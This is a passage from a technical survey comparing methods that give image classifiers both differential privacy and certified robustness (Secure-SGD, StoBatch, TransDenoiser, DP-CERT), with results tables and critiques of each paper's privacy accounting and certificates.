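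| Budget | $p_A$, typical image | Its radius | Clean accuracy, majority vote | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 0.95 | 0.41 | 95% | 74% | 36% |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.21 | 80% | 44% | 12% |
| Tight | 0.60 | 0.06 | 60% | 23% | 4% |

Clean accuracy falls by about a third, while certified accuracy at radius 0.5 falls by almost nine tenths. An image needs half the votes to count as correct, but 97.7% of them to be certified at radius 0.5. As the base classifier gets worse, many images drop below 97.7% long before they drop below half.

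### Clean accuracy and public pretraining

Much of a private network's accuracy can come from data that the privacy budget doesn't cover. The usual method is to pretrain on public images without privacy protection, then fine-tune on the private records with DP-SGD. Bu and Zhang list public pretraining, the training settings and the choice of optimiser as the three factors that matter most for the accuracy and robustness of private models.

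*DPAdapter* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pretrains a network to tolerate the noise added during private fine-tuning. Noise in the gradients ends up in the weights, so the method looks for weights that can change slightly without changing the predictions. At each pretraining step, it uses a large batch of images to find the small weight change that does the most damage, then uses a small batch to improve the network at that point. The researchers pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned privately at $\epsilon=4$ on three datasets. Average accuracy was 77.09%, against 72.92% with ordinary pretraining.

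The table collects clean accuracy at different budgets. All figures are for a single run of the network, without smoothing.

| Source | Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Public pretraining | Private | Not private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tursynbek and colleagues | MNIST | Below 5 | None | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | MNIST | 3 | None | 98.1% | 99.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 3 | None | 85.9% | 89.3% |
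| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3 | ImageNet | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Bu and Zhang | CIFAR-10 | 2 | ImageNet, without labels | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 | 4 | CIFAR-100 | 72.9% | Not given |

Each group in the table used a different network, so the rows don't trace a single curve of accuracy against $\epsilon$. The highest private accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from the strictest budget in the table, $\epsilon=2$, where only the last layer was trained on private data. The network that private training starts from can evidently matter more than a factor of two in $\epsilon$. Pretraining on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, also seems to help far more than pretraining on the 50,000 small images of CIFAR-100, although the last row averages over other datasets too.

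*Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a pretrained feature extractor substantially improves the certificates of smoothed classifiers without lowering their clean accuracy, and makes private classifiers more accurate. A network with both guarantees would probably gain too, but the paper's findings are for separate classifiers and don't establish how much.

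Relying on public data has drawbacks. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* points out that suitable public images may not exist for very sensitive tasks, that someone could have poisoned the public images, and that a pretrained model could contain a hidden backdoor. The privacy guarantee $\epsilon$ also doesn't cover the people in the public images.

A different kind of noise may work better. Gaussian noise on millions of weights has a very large length. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, instead draw a random direction and then a length from a one-dimensional distribution, which makes the noise shorter on average for the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. They report comparable accuracy for neural networks at smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, but they did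 not measure robustness.

### Secure-SGD

Secure-SGD, introduced in *Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism* (Phan, Vu and colleagues, 2019), was the first attempt to give one network both a privacy guarantee and certified robustness. It trains with DP-SGD to protect the training records, and adds Gaussian noise to the first hidden layer to certify predictions, as PixelDP does. The privacy proof covers the weights and the PixelDP proof covers each prediction, and each has its own $\epsilon$.

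Their new mathematics concerns the hidden-layer noise. The classical Gaussian formula holds only up to $\epsilon=1$, which caps PixelDP's radius. They prove that for any $\epsilon>0$ it is enough to have

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{s}+\sqrt{s+\epsilon}\right),\qquad s=\ln\left(\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac1\delta\right).$$

For an image with $p_A=0.99$ at $\sigma=0.25$ and $\delta=0.05$, this raises the PixelDP radius from 0.099 to 0.185, still well below the exact radius of 0.58.

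The noise is also uneven, which is what "heterogeneous" refers to. With $K$ neurons in the layer, neuron $k$ gets noise of variance $\sigma^2 K r_k$, where the shares $r_k$ add up to 1. The average variance stays the same, and the sensitivity becomes

$$\Delta=\max_{x,x'}\sqrt{\sum_{k}\frac{\big(h_k(x)-h_k(x')\big)^2}{K r_k}}$$

for images $x$ and $x'$ one unit apart, where $h_k$ is the neuron's value before the noise. Neurons whose value strongly affects the network's error get a larger share, because an attacker would aim for them.

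Two details weaken the guarantees. First, the shares $r_k$ are averages over the private training images. Phan and colleagues argue that this leaks nothing because the shares serve only the robustness proof. But the finished classifier also uses the shares, and one record changes them slightly, which DP-SGD's accounting doesn't cover. Computing the shares from public images would solve the problem. Second, the formula for the certified radius divides by the robustness $\epsilon$ twice, although the theorem divides by it once. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used the printed formula, a radius found at $\epsilon=4$ would be four times too large.

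The tests used small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with attacks that could change each pixel value only by a limited amount. Conventional accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images labelled correctly, rose by 29.67% on average as the privacy budget for training went from 0.2 to 2 on MNIST, and by 18.17% as it went from 2 to 10 on CIFAR-10. The plots of these results are introduced in the text as certified accuracy, but the caption and the reported gains are for conventional accuracy. Secure-SGD beat plain DP-SGD by 10.74% on MNIST and 3.8% on CIFAR-10.

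Phan and colleagues report certified accuracy for networks without private training, where their noise improved on PixelDP by 8.63% on CIFAR-10 and by 4.17% on MNIST for the smaller attacks.

### StoBatch

StoBatch, the method in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, adds Laplace noise to the training images, the first hidden layer, and the part of the training objective that uses the labels, instead of to the gradients. The network learns only from these noisy quantities, so by the post-processing property further training steps use no extra privacy budget. Each image stays in one fixed batch throughout training, which lets many machines work in parallel, and one CIFAR-10 run took about 3 days instead of more than 30. The network also trains on adversarial examples that StoBatch makes from the noisy images.

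At prediction, the same two layers of noise provide a certificate. If the image noise alone would certify a distance $\kappa$ and the hidden noise alone a distance $\varphi$, the StoBatch theorem certifies

$$\frac{\kappa\varphi}{\kappa+\varphi}.$$

With $\kappa=\varphi=0.2$, the combination certifies a distance of 0.1, half of what either noise certifies by itself, so it is hard to justify. If every prediction draws fresh noise for the image, the later layers only process a noisy image, so the distance $\kappa$ holds whatever noise they add.

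StoBatch's reported results are far better than Secure-SGD's. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.2$, accuracy under attack was 82.7% for StoBatch and 41.64% for Secure-SGD. On CIFAR-10, averaged over attack sizes from 0.05 to 0.5, StoBatch had 45.25% accuracy under attack and 42.59% certified accuracy, compared with 29.08% and 19.58% for Secure-SGD. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 29.78% and 28.31% for StoBatch, compared with 8.99% and 8.72% for Secure-SGD.

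These certified accuracies are hard to believe. Pixel values in StoBatch run from −1 to 1, so the smallest attack, 0.05, is about six steps on the scale from 0 to 255, and the largest is 64 steps. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 makes a total change of 154. When the top class gets 99% of the votes, PixelDP's certificate for Laplace noise covers a total change of 2.3 times the noise scale, so the image noise would need a scale of about 67. Fresh noise of that size would hide any picture whose values lie between −1 and 1. Cohen and colleagues, without any private training, certified robustness to a change of two steps on about 42% of the images.

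The printed algorithm suggests an explanation. It draws one noise vector at the start and adds it to every training image. A network can easily learn to work around a constant offset, however large. But the offset doesn't protect the records, because subtracting one noisy image from another gives exactly the difference between the originals. Anyone who knew one training image could recover all the others from the noisy set. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the privacy proof fails and the budget of 0.2 has no meaning.

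### TransDenoiser

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy and Adversarial Robustness* (Tang, 2021) uses denoised smoothing with a classifier trained on public data. Only the denoiser learns from private records, so only it needs private training. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image and uses the exact certificate of Cohen and colleagues.

Training the denoiser requires noisy images anyway, and Tang wants that noise to count towards the privacy budget. If the image $x$ gets noise $b$, the gradient of the denoiser's error $l$ changes by approximately

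$$\nabla_\theta l(x+b)\approx\nabla_\theta l(x)+A\,b,\qquad A=\nabla_\theta\nabla_x l(x).$$

Noise on the pixels thus turns into noise on the gradient, with covariance $\sigma^2AA^{\top}$. It is stronger in some directions than in others, and privacy depends on the weakest one. Let $S$ be the smallest singular value of $AA^{\top}$. If the budget calls for gradient noise of standard deviation $\xi$, TransDenoiser adds only

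$$\bar\sigma=\sqrt{\xi^2-T\,S\,\sigma^2},$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps. If the term under the root is negative, it adds nothing.

The idea is attractive, but the accounting has serious problems:

- The noise on the image at one step gives the gradient a variance of at least $S\sigma^2$ in every direction. The formula credits each step with $T$ times as much, and in a run of thousands of steps that can cancel most of the noise the budget calls for.
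- An image with 3,072 values can supply noise in at most 3,072 directions. For a denoiser with more weights than that, $S$ is zero for a single image. Averaging over a batch raises the limit.
- The approximation leaves out higher-order terms. Tang applies it only where those terms raise the error $l$, and concludes that they also raise the gradient. A function can lie above another and still have a smaller slope, so this doesn't follow.

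Tang compared several methods on CIFAR-10 and MNIST at $\epsilon=1$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and $\sigma=0.25$, plotting certified accuracy against l2 radius. TransDenoiser's certified accuracy was well above that of Secure-SGD and StoBatch on both datasets. It was close to that of a version with no privacy protection, and Tang attributes this to the small amount of gradient noise TransDenoiser had to add. A version that added the full gradient noise had significantly lower certified accuracy.

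That last comparison is the most useful one in the thesis, because the version with full noise doesn't depend on the doubtful accounting and differs from the unprotected version only in its private training. The gap between them is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of how much the privacy budget reduces certified accuracy.

Tang also varied $\epsilon$ from 0.25 to 2, and accuracy under attacks of l2 length 2.0 rose with $\epsilon$ for all methods. The noise was $\sigma=0.1$ on CIFAR-10 and $\sigma=0.25$ on MNIST. With 100,000 draws, the largest certifiable radii at those noise levels are 0.38 and 0.95, so these results don't show how certificates change with $\epsilon$.

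### The measurements side by side

The table lists the measured results for each method at each training budget. "Under attack" means the share of attacked images classified correctly. For DP-CERT, the accuracy column gives the base classifier's accuracy without noise.

| Method | Dataset | $\epsilon$ | $\delta$ | Noise at prediction | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
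| Secure-SGD | MNIST | 0.2 to 2 | Not given | Gaussian, first hidden layer | Under attack, up 29.67% over the range | Not in the sweep |
| Secure-SGD | CIFAR-10 | 2 to 10 | Not given | The same | Under attack, up 18.17% over the range | Not in the sweep |
| StoBatch | MNIST | 0.2 | 0 | Laplace, image and hidden layer | 82.7% under attack | Not given |
| StoBatch | CIFAR-10 | Not given | 0 | The same | 45.25% under attack | 42.59%, average over l-infinity sizes |
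| StoBatch | Tiny ImageNet | Not given | 0 | The same | 29.78% under attack | 28.31%, average over l-infinity sizes |
| TransDenoiser | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 1 | $10^{-5}$ | Gaussian on image, $\sigma=0.25$ | Plotted only | Plotted by l2 radius |
| TransDenoiser | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 to 2 | $10^{-5}$ | Gaussian on image, $\sigma=0.25$ and 0.1 | Under attack, rises with $\epsilon$ | None |
| DP-CERT | MNIST | 3 | $10^{-5}$ | Gaussian on image, $\sigma=0.25$ | 98.1% | 95.7% at l2 radius 0.25 |
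| DP-CERT | Fashion-MNIST | 3 | $10^{-5}$ | The same | 84.8% | 75.8% at 0.25 |
| DP-CERT | CIFAR-10 | 3 | $10^{-5}$ | The same | 87.6% | 41.8% at 0.25 |

TransDenoiser and the CIFAR-10 version of DP-CERT use public pretraining. Certified accuracy at a small attack size is also plotted for StoBatch, on MNIST at $\epsilon=1$ and on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=2$. On MNIST, PixelDP without private training did better than StoBatch for attack sizes up to 0.2 and worse from 0.3.

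None of these papers reports l2 certificates for a privately trained network below $\epsilon=1$ or above $\epsilon=3$. They report none at any budget for CIFAR-100, SVHN or full ImageNet, and only at $\epsilon=3$ for Fashion-MNIST. Existing methods could fill the gaps, for example by training DP-CERT's networks at $\epsilon=0.5$, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the same data and certifying each of them.

The one direct comparison between methods may not use equal privacy budgets. Wu and colleagues report that DP-CERT gives up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of TransDenoiser on CIFAR-10. They couldn't easily rerun the older methods, so they copied the curves from a 2022 paper on TransDenoiser and used $\epsilon=3$ for their own networks. Tang's thesis has curves of this kind at $\epsilon=1$, and if those are the ones they copied, DP-CERT had three times the budget. The two methods' networks also differ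 in size and in how they use public data.

### Epsilons that count different neighbours

Two values of $\epsilon$ are comparable only if they refer to the same kind of neighbour and the same $\delta$. The training budgets in the table are defined for neighbouring training sets, while PixelDP's $\epsilon$ is defined for neighbouring images. Secure-SGD's plots for $\epsilon=8$ in the PixelDP sense describe a network with less noise, and don't measure the privacy of its training records. No image could pass PixelDP's condition at $\epsilon=8$ and $\delta=0.05$, because the term $(1+e^{\epsilon})\delta$ alone is 149 and a class score can't exceed 1. This value of $\epsilon$ only sets the noise, and the certificate uses a smaller value for each image.

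The privacy budget for the same two images depends on which norm is used to measure the distance between them. Yan and colleagues found that converting an l2 limit on sensitivity into the l1 limit that Laplace noise needs would multiply the budget by about 111 in their vision transformer, even though the noise and the network stay the same.

StoBatch seems to mix the two meanings in one budget. The term for the noisy training images is correct for two images whose pixel values differ by a total of 1. Two MNIST images can differ by as much as 1,568, since each has 784 values between −1 and 1. Even with fresh noise for every image, the total budget would then be far too small for a guarantee about whole records.

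Definitions of privacy for whole records also vary. Some proofs compare training sets that differ by adding or removing one record, and others compare sets that differ by replacing one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of $\epsilon=3$ in the first sense only ensures $\epsilon=6$ in the second, with a larger $\delta$.

The gap is much wider when one person contributes many records. In federated learning, many users train a shared model without pooling their data. *Certified Robustness for Free in Differentially Private Federated Learning* separates privacy for each user from privacy for each training example. If a phone holds 500 of its owner's photographs, a guarantee of $\epsilon=0.1$ for each photograph, with $\delta=0$, becomes $\epsilon=50$ for the owner. A network with $\epsilon=3$ for each user would protect that person far better, although its stated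 $\epsilon$ is thirty times larger.
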